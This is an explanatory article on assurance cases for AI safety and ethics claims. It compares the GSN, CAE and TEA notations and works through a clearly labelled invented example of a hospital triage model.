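# Assurance case notations for safety and ethics claims about AI systems

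## What is an assurance case, and why is it used for AI?

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. The best-known kind is the safety case, whose main claim is that a system is acceptably safe. Engineers wrote safety cases for reactors, oil platforms and railways long before machine-learning models had them. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), a handbook from a British network of safety engineers, points out that the method suits other properties equally well. An ethics assurance case has the same structure as a safety case, but its main claim concerns an ethical property such as fairness.

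A claim is a statement that can be true or false and that the case is meant to support. Large claims usually rest on smaller ones, called sub-claims. Evidence is a test result, document or other item that the author cites in support of a claim, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Context specifies the conditions under which the author makes the claim, such as the version of the system, who uses it and where. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, holds that nobody can argue for safety without a context, and uses an ordinary house brick as an example.

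### An invented example: a hospital triage model

Suppose a hospital wants to use a model that rates arriving patients as urgent or non-urgent. This example and its figures are invented. The developer's main claim is that the model treats patient groups fairly when trained staff use it in one emergency department. The trained staff and the single department are the claim's context, so the claim does not cover untrained staff or other hospitals.

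Two sub-claims support the main claim. Sub-claim 1 is that the rate at which urgent patients are wrongly rated non-urgent differs by at most 2 percentage points between two groups of patients. As evidence, the developer ran the model on past cases. It wrongly rated 41 of 1,000 urgent cases in one group (4.1 per cent) and 56 of 1,000 in the other (5.6 per cent), a difference of 1.5 points. Sub-claim 2 is that staff correct wrong ratings. As evidence, 36 of 40 nurses corrected an error planted in an exercise.

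Now suppose the developer sends the hospital only the numbers. A board member who reads 41, 56 and 36 out of 40 cannot tell whether the results are good, why a gap of 1.5 points is small enough, or how an exercise for nurses relates to fairness between patients. To see this, the board member needs the argument that the model's errors fall on the two groups at similar rates and that staff catch errors before they do harm. A reader who disagrees could then challenge a specific part of the argument, for example by rejecting the 2-point limit or denying that similar error rates amount to fair treatment.

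Kelly saw the same gap in real safety cases. Some contained hundreds of pages of failure analysis but barely explained how it related to the safety objectives, so readers had to guess the argument. Kelly calls evidence without an argument "unexplained" and also considers an argument unfounded if no evidence supports it.

### Toulmin's model and defeasible support

The usual account of what such an argument contains comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in the 1950s set out to describe how people reason outside mathematics. One of Toulmin's examples runs: scarcely any Swedes are Roman Catholics; Petersen is a Swede; so, almost certainly, Petersen is not a Roman Catholic. The premises give good reason to accept the conclusion and still leave room for it to be false. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, traces all the notations for safety arguments back to this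 model, which has six elements. Applied to sub-claim 1 of the triage case, they look like this:

| Element | Role | In the triage case |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The conclusion | Error rates differ by at most 2 points between the groups |
| Data (or grounds) | The facts offered in support | 41 and 56 wrong ratings per 1,000 urgent past cases |
| Warrant | The reason the data bear on the claim | Results on past cases indicate how the model will rate new patients |
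| Backing | Support for the warrant | For instance, a comparison of past and present patients |
| Qualifier | The strength of the conclusion | "Presumably" |
| Rebuttal | Circumstances in which the claim might fail | The hospital installs a different version of the model |

Support of this kind is defeasible, meaning that new information can overturn it even though all the original evidence remains true. If the hospital installs a new version of the model, the counts of 41 and 56 errors are still correct for the old version, but they are no longer much evidence about the model in use. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, compares defeaters to the hazards of a physical system and recommends that reviewers search for them just as systematically.

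Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, nevertheless thinks Toulmin's influence on the field is unfortunate. Logic separates an argument's form from its subject matter, so anyone who accepts the premises of a valid argument must accept its conclusion. Toulmin gave up that separation. Practitioners have also adopted his model incompletely, since assurance cases seldom include the qualifier, which would tell a reader how firmly to take each step.

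Rushby proposes confining the uncertainty to the links between evidence and claims, and requiring sub-claims to strictly imply the claim above them. If they merely suggest it, some premise must be missing. The author should add that premise if they know it. If they do not, they cannot estimate how much doubt it leaves. Rushby concedes that no list of premises about the real world is ever complete, but argues that a definite commitment gives reviewers something to attack. In the triage case, the developer would have to state explicitly that any model with the two listed properties counts as fair in this department, which many readers would want to dispute.

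### From prescriptive rules to goals

Early safety laws set specific requirements for builders. Inspectors and engineering societies studied past accidents, above all boiler explosions, and wrote down remedies, such as fitting a safety valve or drilling rivet holes instead of punching them. These rules worked well for machines that resembled earlier ones but did little to prevent new kinds of failure.

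The British nuclear industry was the first to take a different approach, the safety case. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, a 1957 fire in a plutonium-producing reactor at Windscale led to the country's first nuclear licensing act and its first nuclear inspectorate. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) dates the adoption of safety cases to 1965. Rushby says the industry used them for reactor design from the 1950s and that legislation made them compulsory in 1965. A condition of each site licence still requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety.

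A government committee under Lord Robens generalised the idea in 1972, arguing that those who create a risk are responsible for controlling it and that regulations should set goals and leave the methods open. Offshore oil was still under an older permit system on 6 July 1988, when the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea exploded and 167 people died. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended safety cases, and Parliament's regulations followed in 1992. The Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) explains that operators had to show that their management systems were adequate and that they had reduced the risk to personnel from major accidents as far as was reasonably practicable. From the end of November 1995 it was illegal to run an installation whose safety case the regulator had not accepted.

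Under prescriptive rules, an operator claimed safety by showing that it complied with the regulator's requirements. If anyone had reasoned from compliance to safety, it was the committee that wrote the rules. Under a goal-based regime, the operator chooses the methods and must argue that they meet the goal.

Early safety cases were mostly narratives. In the late 1970s, Britain was considering an American reactor design that relied on computers for safety-critical functions, including shutdown, and engineers found that they had no good way to fit software into such a safety case. According to Rushby, they responded with the "structured safety case", which had to include an explicit argument that the evidence met the goals. These arguments were still written in prose and hard to follow. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid reported in 1995 that they always had to annotate and cross-reference industrial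 safety cases to find the reasoning, though it was often convincing once found. Diagrams such as those of the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which draws claims, reasoning steps, context and evidence as linked shapes, were developed in response to this difficulty.

### The Nimrod warning

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel touched a hot pipe. It exploded, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had concluded that the aircraft was safe.

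In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry and wrote *The Nimrod Review* (2009), says that the aircraft's original manufacturers did all the work on its safety case. Nobody who flew or maintained the Nimrods took part, and few of them knew that the safety case existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, with 40 per cent of the risks still open or badly mitigated, including the one that destroyed Nimrod XV230. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), which reprints the inquiry's list of shortcomings for its own inspectors, adds that the full document was accessible from only one computer terminal, at one of the manufacturer's sites.

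Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety". Some of the criticisms concern bulk and bureaucracy, but the most serious one goes to the reasoning. Authors who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find what they are looking for, because they never ask what might make it unsafe. The review therefore proposed the name "Risk Case". Haddon-Cave did not exempt diagrams, and described GSN drawings yards long that gave their makers a "false comfort in complexity". All the same, the inquiry recommended keeping safety cases, in a shorter form that the people who operate the equipment help to write, and Haddon-Cave still called them invaluable. (Whether they reduce accidents is a separate question, on which robust evidence is scarce.)

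### Why AI developers and ethicists took up the method

People come to trust a checklist after it has worked well in use. Rushby notes that the guidelines for airliner software list 71 objectives without stating why they suffice, and that people accept them because aircraft built under them have an extraordinarily good record. AI systems have no comparable record, and the methods for testing them change faster than standards bodies can write standards. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, recommend safety cases to developers of the most capable general-purpose models for two main reasons. The first is flexibility, since each developer can use whatever tests and safeguards suit its system, as long as it explains why they are enough. The second is that writing out the argument exposes gaps in it to both the developer and outside reviewers.

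The drawback of that freedom is that a case written for one system may be read only by its authors and a regulator, whereas hundreds of specialists may scrutinise an industry guideline. Rushby proposes starting from argument patterns, which are templates that a whole community has examined.

Ethicists took up the method because a developer can endorse published AI principles, such as fairness, respect for autonomy and the avoidance of harm, without showing that any particular system complies with them. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) applies the safety engineers' procedure, which is to start from an ethical claim about one system, break it into sub-claims, and attach evidence to each, so that a reader can judge them one at a time. Habli and colleagues add that principles conflict, for instance when a measure that makes a system safer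 also makes it less fair, and that an explicit argument lets the people affected see which trade-off the developer made and contest it.

Toulmin's model may fit ethics claims better than it fits engineering ones. Rushby objected that Toulmin designed it for disputes in which people do not share premises, whereas engineers mostly do. But Rushby grants its appeal in ethics, where reasonable people can start from different premises and reach different conclusions. Engineers who disagree about a valve can test it, but readers of the triage case may accept every figure in it and still disagree about whether a gap of 1.5 points is fair.

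### Argument, notation and data format

People use "assurance case" loosely to mean an argument, a diagram of the argument or the file that holds the diagram. The argument is the reasoning, which in the triage example is that similar error rates and staff who correct mistakes together amount to fair treatment. It is the same argument whether it is written in English, written in French or drawn as boxes and arrows.

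A notation is a set of symbols, and rules for joining them, that displays an argument to a reader. GSN and Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) are both notations. Ordinary prose can also present the argument, though less tidily. The data format determines how a software tool stores the claims and links, and whether another tool can open them. The Object Management Group, an industry standards body, publishes one format, the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), and many assurance-case tools can exchange files in it.

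Any one of the three can be sound while another is flawed. A diagram can follow every rule of its notation and still show bad reasoning, and a file can load without error and contain no reasoning at all. Kelly similarly points out that an organisation can have a document entitled "Safety Case" without having a safety case, because the document contains no compelling argument. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid had to annotate cases with the opposite problem, where the form hid sound arguments. British guidance therefore leaves the form open. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group accepts a paper document, an electronic document or a model inside a tool, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation prescribes no format as long as an inspector can trace the claims through the arguments to the evidence.

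## How do GSN and CAE draw an argument?

GSN and CAE both show an argument as shapes joined by arrows, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. British engineers developed both notations to make the reasoning in a safety case visible. GSN came from a project at the University of York in the early 1990s and drew on Toulmin's model and on methods for breaking software requirements into goals. CAE came from Adelard, a safety consultancy in London. The main difference is that GSN has a written standard that fixes the shapes and lists every permitted arrow, while CAE has short definitions on which some users have built stricter versions.

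The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) defines the rules of GSN. A volunteer working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) maintains the standard. Versions 1 and 2 appeared in 2011 and 2018, and there seems to be no Version 4.

### The elements of GSN

Core GSN has six types of element. Each element has a shape, a short text and an identifier that is unique within the argument.

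| Element | Shape | What it presents | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | One sentence that can be true or false |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | The reasoning between a goal and the goals that support it | A brief description of the approach |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence | A noun phrase |
| Context | Box with rounded ends | The scope of a claim, or the meaning of a term | A noun phrase for a document, a full sentence for an explanation |
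| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | A statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported | A full sentence |
| Justification | Oval marked "J" | The author's reason for a claim, its phrasing or a strategy | A full sentence |

Despite their names, a GSN goal is a claim about how things are, and a solution is only a pointer to evidence. Because a solution makes no claim, the wording rules allow its circle to hold "Fairness test report" but not "The model passed its fairness test". A goal above it must state what the report shows. A reader can then accept that the report is accurate but deny that it establishes the goal.

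Contexts, assumptions and justifications sit to the left and right of the main argument. A context or assumption attached to a goal applies to the whole argument beneath that goal, so the author need not repeat it, and nothing lower down should contradict the context. A justification applies only to the element it is attached to.

### The links of GSN

GSN has two kinds of arrow. SupportedBy, a line with a solid head, runs from a claim down to whatever supports it. It can connect a goal to another goal, a strategy or a solution, and a strategy to a goal. InContextOf, a line with a hollow head, can connect a goal or a strategy to a context, an assumption or a justification. Core GSN permits no other connections, so an author cannot connect a strategy directly to a solution or attach a context to a solution.

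An author who draws two sub-goals under a goal in GSN asserts that the truth of both is enough to establish the goal. A strategy explains that step without changing the assertion, so the author may omit it where the step is already clear. If two strategies appear under one goal, the goal needs both lines of argument. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) lists this among the points that Version 3 emphasises. A finished GSN diagram therefore has no symbol to show that either of two lines of argument would be enough, and *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) includes such alternative support among the matters GSN leaves open.

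The arrows may never form a loop. One goal may support several others, but no goal may support itself, even indirectly, or supply its own context. Suppose the triage developer argued that the model makes few errors because it mostly agrees with the labels on past cases, and then argued that the labels are right because the model agrees with them. Each claim would depend on the other for support, and both could be false. A reader can easily miss a loop like this in a diagram that runs over many pages, but software can find it.

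### The triage case in GSN

SCSC's guidance for drawing a diagram from the top down follows six steps that Kelly devised. The author states a goal, records the basis on which it holds, chooses a strategy, records the basis for the strategy, and then either writes sub-goals and starts again or cites evidence. For the invented triage model, the steps might produce this:

```
G1, goal: The triage model treats patient groups fairly.
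|
|-- InContextOf --> C1, context: Trained staff use the model
|                   in one emergency department.
|
+-- SupportedBy --> S1, strategy: Argument over the model's errors
    |               and their correction by staff
    |
    |-- SupportedBy --> G2, goal: The rates at which the model wrongly
    |   |               rates urgent patients non-urgent differ by at
    |   |               most 2 percentage points between the groups.
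    |   |
    |   |-- InContextOf --> A1, assumption: Past cases resemble the
    |   |                   patients the department will receive.
    |   |
    |   +-- SupportedBy --> Sn1, solution: Test report on past cases
    |
    +-- SupportedBy --> G3, goal: Staff correct wrong ratings.
        |
        +-- SupportedBy --> Sn2, solution: Report on the nurses' exercise
```

The prose version put the trained staff and the single department in a subordinate clause of the main claim. In the diagram they are a context on G1, so they apply to everything below it, including the two reports. A reviewer can therefore ask whether the 2,000 past cases came from this department, and whether the 40 nurses in the exercise had the same training as its staff. A1 corresponds to Toulmin's warrant. S1 shows that the author divided fairness into two topics, the model's errors and the staff's corrections.

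The diagram still doesn't explain why a gap of 2 points is small enough. A justification attached to G2 could do so, but SCSC lets authors decide when a claim needs justifying. No box defines "fairly" either. SCSC's guidance also allows this, because it holds that an author need not define "safe" in a top-level goal when the argument underneath gives the word its meaning. That is reasonable for a machine press, the standard's own running example. In an ethics assurance case, where the meaning of "fairly" is contested, it lets an author choose a meaning through G2 and G3 without stating it. A reader with a different idea of fairness can object to S1, but S1 only describes an approach and makes no claim that could be false.

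### The elements and links of CAE

Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* defines an argument narrowly, as a description of the approach that supports one claim, for example "argue by considering safety of subsystems". Claims and evidence have their usual meanings. Diagrams usually show claims as ellipses, arguments as rounded boxes and evidence as rectangles. A CAE argument corresponds roughly to a GSN strategy, and CAE evidence to a GSN solution.

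CAE has no equivalent of the GSN standard's list of permitted links. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019), which translates both notations into the SACM schema, found no official definition of CAE's structure and used three links. IsSubClaimOf links a claim to a larger claim, Supports links an argument to a claim, and IsEvidenceFor links evidence to a claim. These names read from the support to the thing supported, whereas GSN's SupportedBy reads the other way. Adelard also allows evidence to support an argument, which none of the three links covers.

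CAE authors often attach a further claim to the argument node, stating what must be true for the step to work. Older texts call it a side-warrant, after Toulmin, and recent ones call it a side-claim. In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), for example, the argument that an AI system poses no cyber risk goes through a list of ways the system might cause harm, and a side-claim states that the list is complete. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) summarises a version of CAE that builds in Rushby's demand for strict implication. In this version, the side-claim supplies whatever the sub-claims lack to imply the parent claim, and the author must flag any step where the implication still doesn't hold.

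People often apply the notations less strictly in practice. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) omits many side-claims to save space, and warns that a real application would have to state and justify them. A reader who copies such a diagram unchanged may leave out the claim that a critic would attack first.

CAE has no dedicated shape for context. Adelard lets authors explain terms and scope in the claim itself, while *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) puts context in a general-purpose node labelled "other". In CAE, an assumption is a claim that the author asserts without support.

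To guide the choice of argument, Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014), in *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, analysed the structure of real cases and derived a small set of standard steps, or blocks. There are five, and the triage case has a use for each:

- Decomposition splits a claim into parts, as when the developer divides fair treatment into the model's errors and the staff's corrections.
- Concretion makes a vague claim precise. "Similar error rates" becomes "rates that differ by at most 2 percentage points".
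- Substitution replaces a claim with a similar one that is easier to assess, here by testing the model on past cases instead of future patients.
- Calculation derives a claim by working it out from others: rates of 5.6 and 4.1 per cent give a difference of 1.5 points.
- Evidence incorporation ties an item of evidence to the claim that it directly supports.

### The triage case in CAE

In the CAE version below, each line supports the line it is nested under. The wording of Claim 1 now includes the context, and GSN's assumption A1 has become Side-claim 2.

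```
Claim 1: The triage model treats patient groups fairly when trained
|        staff use it in one emergency department.
|
+-- Argument 1 (decomposition): By the model's errors and their
    |                           correction by staff
    |
    |-- Side-claim 1: Any model with these two properties treats
    |                 patient groups fairly in this department.
    |                 (No support yet)
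    |
    |-- Claim 2: For new patients, the rates of wrong non-urgent
    |   |        ratings differ by at most 2 percentage points.
    |   |
    |   +-- Argument 2 (substitution): From past cases to new patients
    |       |
    |       |-- Side-claim 2 (assumption): Past cases resemble the
    |       |                              patients the department
    |       |                              will receive.
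    |       |
    |       +-- Claim 3: On past cases, the rates differed by 1.5 points.
    |           |
    |           +-- Evidence 1: Test report on past cases
    |
    +-- Claim 4: Staff correct wrong ratings.
        |
        +-- Evidence 2: Report on the nurses' exercise
```

Side-claim 1 has no counterpart in the GSN diagram, and writing it down exposes a flaw in the argument. The exercise tested whether nurses catch a planted error, but not whether they catch errors equally often in both patient groups. Suppose they caught 90 per cent of the errors in the first group and 50 per cent in the second. About 4 urgent patients per 1,000 in the first group and 28 in the second would still have the wrong rating, a gap of 2.4 percentage points. The model unaided produced a gap of only 1.5 points. Staff would be correcting wrong ratings, as Claim 4 states, but their corrections would make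 the outcome less equal. To fix the argument, the developer would have to strengthen Claim 4 to cover each group separately and run a different exercise.

A careful GSN author could find the same gap in the argument, but GSN's rules don't direct the author to it, because a GSN strategy describes a step without asserting that it works. The author can also leave the strategy out.

### When evidence may attach directly to a claim

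Under Version 3 of the GSN standard, a solution that supports an argument always attaches directly to a goal. It cannot attach to a strategy, since a strategy may rest only on goals. However, Adelard's summary of GSN, on the website for its own diagramming tool, describes a solution as supporting "the goal or strategy", so an author who follows it can draw a diagram that breaks the standard.

Versions of CAE differ on whether evidence must connect to a claim through an argument node. Adelard treats the node as optional but often good practice. Evidence may attach directly to a claim when the approach is straightforward or the intended audience understands it well. In the stricter version that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, evidence always connects to a claim through its own argument node, the evidence incorporation block. That block may support only a claim about what was measured. A substitution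 block then links that claim to a claim about what the measurement means.

The diagram uses Adelard's shorter route for Evidence 2. Under the stricter rule, the exercise report would directly support only the claim that 36 of 40 nurses corrected one planted error. Getting from that claim to "Staff correct wrong ratings" would require a second step, with a side-claim that nurses behave on a crowded night shift as they did in the exercise. A GSN author can add the same intermediate goal, but the notation doesn't require it.

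The notations also treat assumptions differently. A GSN assumption has no support by definition, so a developer who later finds evidence for A1 by comparing past and present patients must redraw A1 as a goal or argue for it elsewhere. In CAE, the same statement is already a claim, and the developer can add the comparison beneath it as evidence. GSN therefore makes it easy to leave an assumption unsupported, while a CAE diagram shows where evidence is missing.

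Version 3 added a partial remedy, the assurance claim point. This is a small solid square that an author places on an arrow, or on an element that refers to a document, to show that a separate argument gives reasons for trusting it. A square on the arrow between G1 and S1 could lead to an argument that the two sub-goals amount to fairness. This keeps the main diagram short, but the most disputed reasoning may be on another page.

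### Unfinished parts and reusable patterns

A small hollow diamond beneath a GSN goal or strategy marks it as undeveloped, which means the author has deliberately left it without further support. If the nurses' exercise had not yet taken place, G3 would have a diamond beneath it instead of Sn2. CAE needs no mark for this, because a claim with nothing beneath it is visibly unfinished unless the author has labelled it an assumption.

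A small triangle marks an element as uninstantiated, meaning that its text still contains blanks. For example, "{System} treats patient groups fairly in {setting}" is uninstantiated until someone replaces the words in curly brackets with a specific system and setting. An element can carry both marks when it lacks both details and support.

Blanks of this kind make argument patterns possible. GSN has three further symbols for the parts of a pattern that vary from case to case, all of which sit on the arrows:

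- A solid ball means that the branch repeats. A label gives the number of copies, and without a label there must be at least one.
- A hollow ball means that the author may include the branch or leave it out.
- A solid diamond offers a choice among several branches, with a label such as "1 of 3".

The triage argument compares two groups of patients, but a hospital may need to compare six. A pattern could contain one goal about the error rate for {group}, with a solid ball labelled *n*, and each hospital would make one copy of the goal for each of its groups. With a solid diamond, the author could choose to support each copy with either past cases or a live trial.

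SCSC expects the author of a pattern to write a description to accompany the diagram. It should cover, among other topics, what the pattern is for, when it applies, what work remains after someone has used it, and what mistakes people commonly make. The finished argument must not contain any pattern symbols unless the same fragment would recur for dozens of requirements. In that case, the author may deliver the fragment once as a template, with a table of the values that fill its blanks.

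CAE's five blocks are related in purpose to GSN patterns, but each block standardises one step of reasoning, whereas a pattern can lay out an entire argument. A single side-claim can state the conditions for using one step soundly, but it is much harder to state in advance every condition under which a whole borrowed argument will hold for a new system.

### Modules

Different organisations often hold different parts of a case. In the triage example, the developer knows the model's error rates, but only the hospital may know how its nurses work. GSN lets each keep its own argument in a module. If the hospital marks its goal "Staff correct wrong ratings" as public, the developer can cite it through an away goal, a rectangle with an extra compartment that names the other module. The away goal must repeat the hospital's wording exactly, and the developer may not add support beneath it, because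 that support belongs in the hospital's module.

A developer who draws the away goal also asserts that the two modules' contexts agree. If the hospital tested only its day staff and the developer's claim covers all hours, the combined argument fails even though each module is sound by itself. GSN provides a contract module for cases where the match is complicated or the author does not yet know who will supply the support. It holds a separate argument about how a goal in one module supports a goal in another, and it can include reasons to think their contexts are consistent. An overview diagram can then show just the modules and the arrows between them. The ban on loops applies there as well, so two modules may support each other only if no goal ends up supporting itself.

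Sources disagree about whether CAE has modules. According to *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel*, it has none. Two years later, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* described a "sub-case" node that repeats a claim from another module, which is close to GSN's away goal. Most likely, software tools provide modules for CAE although the notation itself has no agreed rules for them. If so, two organisations that draw their parts of a case in different tools would have to agree on those rules themselves.

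### Recording objections

Version 3 of GSN added the first standard way to draw a reason for doubt, which SCSC connects with Haddon-Cave's criticism of bias in safety cases. A dashed arrow called Challenges runs from a goal or solution to the part of the argument it disputes, which can be any element or link. If the challenge succeeds, the author crosses out the target but leaves it in the diagram. A challenge can itself be challenged, so a diagram can show an objection, a reply and an answer to the reply.

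The critic has to aim correctly. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which uses CAE, distinguishes three kinds of defeater, and each has a natural target in the GSN diagram of the triage case:

| Kind of defeater | What it disputes | Example | Target in GSN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim itself | A live trial finds a gap of 3 points between the groups | G2 |
| Undermining | The evidence | The test report miscounts the errors | Sn1 |
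| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | The nurses knew that the exercise contained an error | The arrow from G3 to Sn2 |

SCSC warns particularly against mistaking the last kind for an attack on the evidence. Even if the nurses had advance warning, the report would still be accurate, because 36 of 40 did correct the error. The fault would be in using the report to support G3, so a cross through Sn2 would wrongly discard the report itself.

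When a goal has several sub-goals, the arrows under it form a single inference, so a critic must challenge the strategy rather than individual arrows. If the author left the strategy out, someone has to add one before the critic can object to the inference.

In the strict version of CAE, a defeater is a node with its own sub-case, which either supports or refutes it. Bloomfield and Rushby also require that a completed case contain no unrefuted defeaters except those its authors have identified as residual risks. GSN's formal rules cover how to draw a challenge and mark a defeat but include no such requirement, so a GSN diagram can follow all of them and still leave a serious objection unanswered.

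## How do simplified colour-coded diagrams differ from GSN?

Simplified diagrams keep GSN's basic layout, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom, but drop most of its symbols. GSN's symbols for patterns, modules and challenges suit engineers who use the notation every week, but they are a lot to learn for a nurse or a patient representative who wants to check one claim about fairness. The Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance (TEA) platform is a well-documented example of the simplified approach. It is an open-source web tool that researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, developed with the University of York.

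The Alan Turing Institute's *Components of an Assurance Case* describes cases built on the platform as "less expressive than others but (hopefully) easier to understand". It cites no test with readers, so experiments would still be needed to show that the cases are easier to understand. The Alan Turing Institute and University of York's *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform* explains that the developers accepted this trade-off because they wanted more kinds of people to help set standards for principles such as fairness, including people in sectors with little experience of data-driven technology.

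### Origins in guidance on explaining AI decisions

TEA's vocabulary resembles that of earlier guidance on explaining AI decisions, written by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, with the Turing Institute. The ICO's *Annexe 5* divides an assurance case into top-level normative goals, claims, arguments and evidence. A normative goal is something worth achieving, such as fairness or safety. Claims describe the properties a system needs to achieve it. For a fairness goal, one such property is that the quantity the model predicts does not itself reflect structural discrimination.

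The annexe does not mention TEA, but its approach closely resembles TEA's. The TEA Platform's *TEA Product Compendium* includes an early plan of the platform's database that labels the main claim "TopLevelNormativeGoal", and the platform still separates goals from properties, as the annexe does.

In the ICO's scheme, however, an argument supplies a warrant, the reason why the evidence and sub-claims establish the claim. TEA has an optional strategy instead. The TEA Platform's draft *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform Standard* (2024) requires that a strategy contain nothing that affects the validity of the argument. Under that rule, a strategy is only a heading, and deleting every strategy in a case would not change what the case claims.

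The ICO also recommended a different way to reach lay readers. It suggested giving the person affected by a decision a plain-language summary, backed by a detailed version for experts and auditors. TEA simplifies the diagram that everyone uses. (The ICO is now reviewing its guidance because of the Data (Use and Access) Act.)

### The five elements

TEA's original scheme has five elements. The colours below come from the TEA Platform's *Assurance Case Editor*, a page written for software developers.

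| Element | What it presents | GSN counterpart | Shape and colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal claim | The value or principle that the case is about | Goal | Blue rectangle |
| Property claim | A specific, testable claim about the system or project | Goal | Light blue rectangle |
| Strategy | How the author divides up a claim | Strategy | Green parallelogram |
| Evidence | An item that supports a property claim | Solution | Orange circle or rounded shape |
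| Context | The conditions under which a claim holds | Context | Grey rounded rectangle |

The current TEA Platform's *Element Types Guide* lists only four core elements. Context, justifications and assumptions are now attributes, which are notes that an author attaches to a claim or strategy. Some other pages still list context as an element, including the *Module Summary* in the platform's training course. The addition of assumptions matters more than the change in the number of elements. In mid-2024 the editor had no place for assumptions, so a workshop handout from TEA-DT, a project on digital twins, advised authors to state them in the comments.

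Some of the simplicity comes from advice rather than rules. The TEA-DT handout tells authors not to write an essay in the boxes, and the draft standard recommends at most three levels of nested property claims.

### Goal claims and property claims

GSN uses the same rectangle for every claim, from "The model is fair" down to "The log file is complete". TEA divides claims into goal claims and property claims to represent ethical deliberation better. The Turing Institute's running example is the goal claim that a system is explainable to users. That claim doesn't specify which users, by what technique, or what they can do if the explanation doesn't satisfy them. Property claims give such details, for instance that the model is interpretable and that its users have had training.

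The division shows a reader where the author moved from a value to a measurable property. In the triage case, "treats patient groups fairly" is a goal claim and "differ by at most 2 percentage points" is a property claim. A board member who accepts every property claim but rejects the goal claim can tell that the disagreement is not about the test data, so more testing is unlikely to settle it.

Authors may put the boundary in the wrong place. One of the platform's own examples of a property claim is "Training data includes representative samples from all demographic groups", but people can argue about what counts as representative almost as much as about what counts as fair. The guide defines goal claims as stating what *should* be true, yet its examples, such as "The AI model produces fair outcomes for all demographic groups", state what *is* true. It is better to follow the examples, because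 the claim that a model should be fair can be true even when the model is unfair.

### Which links TEA permits

The Turing Institute's earlier documentation permits five support links. A goal claim may rest on strategies or directly on property claims. A strategy may rest only on property claims, and a property claim may rest on evidence or narrower property claims.

A later tutorial, the Alan Turing Institute's *Pouring Your First Cup of TEA*, adds a link from property claim to strategy, and the current guide keeps it. The TEA Platform's quick reference, *Platform Basics*, still gives the original five links. Those five would let an author explain how the main claim is divided, but not how any claim below it is divided. With the extra link, the triage developer could place a strategy such as "Argument over each pair of patient groups" under the claim about error rates. The software blocks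 forbidden links, so authors are unlikely to draw one by accident.

No version permits a link from a goal claim straight to evidence, whereas GSN lets an author attach a solution directly to the top goal. TEA forbids this on the ground that a goal claim is not specific enough for evidence to bear on it directly. The triage developer therefore cannot place the test report under "treats patient groups fairly" without first stating a property that the report is meant to establish. The strict version of CAE has a similar rule but also requires a reason for each step, which TEA does not.

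TEA allows more in an evidence box than GSN does. GSN's wording rules keep findings out of solutions, so every finding appears as a claim. The TEA guide recommends entries such as a fairness audit "showing demographic parity within 2%", where demographic parity means that groups receive favourable outcomes at similar rates. This lets a lay reader see the result without opening the report. But if the finding appears only in the evidence box, a critic who accepts that the audit took place but disputes its result has no separate claim to challenge.

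TEA also arranges claims as a tree. In the TEA Platform's *Assurance Case Model*, which documents how the software stores a case, each element has a single parent, except evidence, which can support several claims. In GSN, one goal can support several others. A tree cannot contain a loop, so TEA diagrams cannot be circular. But an author who needs the same claim in two places must type it twice, and the argument could still be circular if one copy helps support the other.

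### The triage case in the simplified form

Here is the invented triage case again, with TEA's original five elements:

```
G1, goal claim (blue): The triage model treats patient groups fairly.
|
|-- C1, context (grey): Trained staff use the model in one
|                       emergency department.
|
+-- S1, strategy (green): Argument over the model's errors and
    |                     their correction by staff
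    |
    |-- P1, property claim (light blue): The rates at which the model
    |   |   wrongly rates urgent patients non-urgent differ by at most
    |   |   2 percentage points between the groups.
    |   |
    |   +-- E1, evidence (orange): Test report on past cases
    |
    +-- P2, property claim (light blue): Staff correct wrong ratings.
        |
        +-- E2, evidence (orange): Report on the nurses' exercise
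```

This diagram is nearly the same as the GSN version and lacks only A1, the assumption that past cases resemble the patients the department will receive. The author could write A1 as context on P1, since the TEA Platform glossary defines context as including assumptions. But a reader would then probably take it as a limit on the claim's scope rather than something the developer has left unproved. The current version of TEA solves this by allowing A1 to be attached to P1 as an assumption.

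For a small case like this one, the simplification loses very little. The serious gap was already in the GSN diagram. Neither version states that any model with these two properties treats patient groups fairly. CAE makes that claim explicit in its side-claim.

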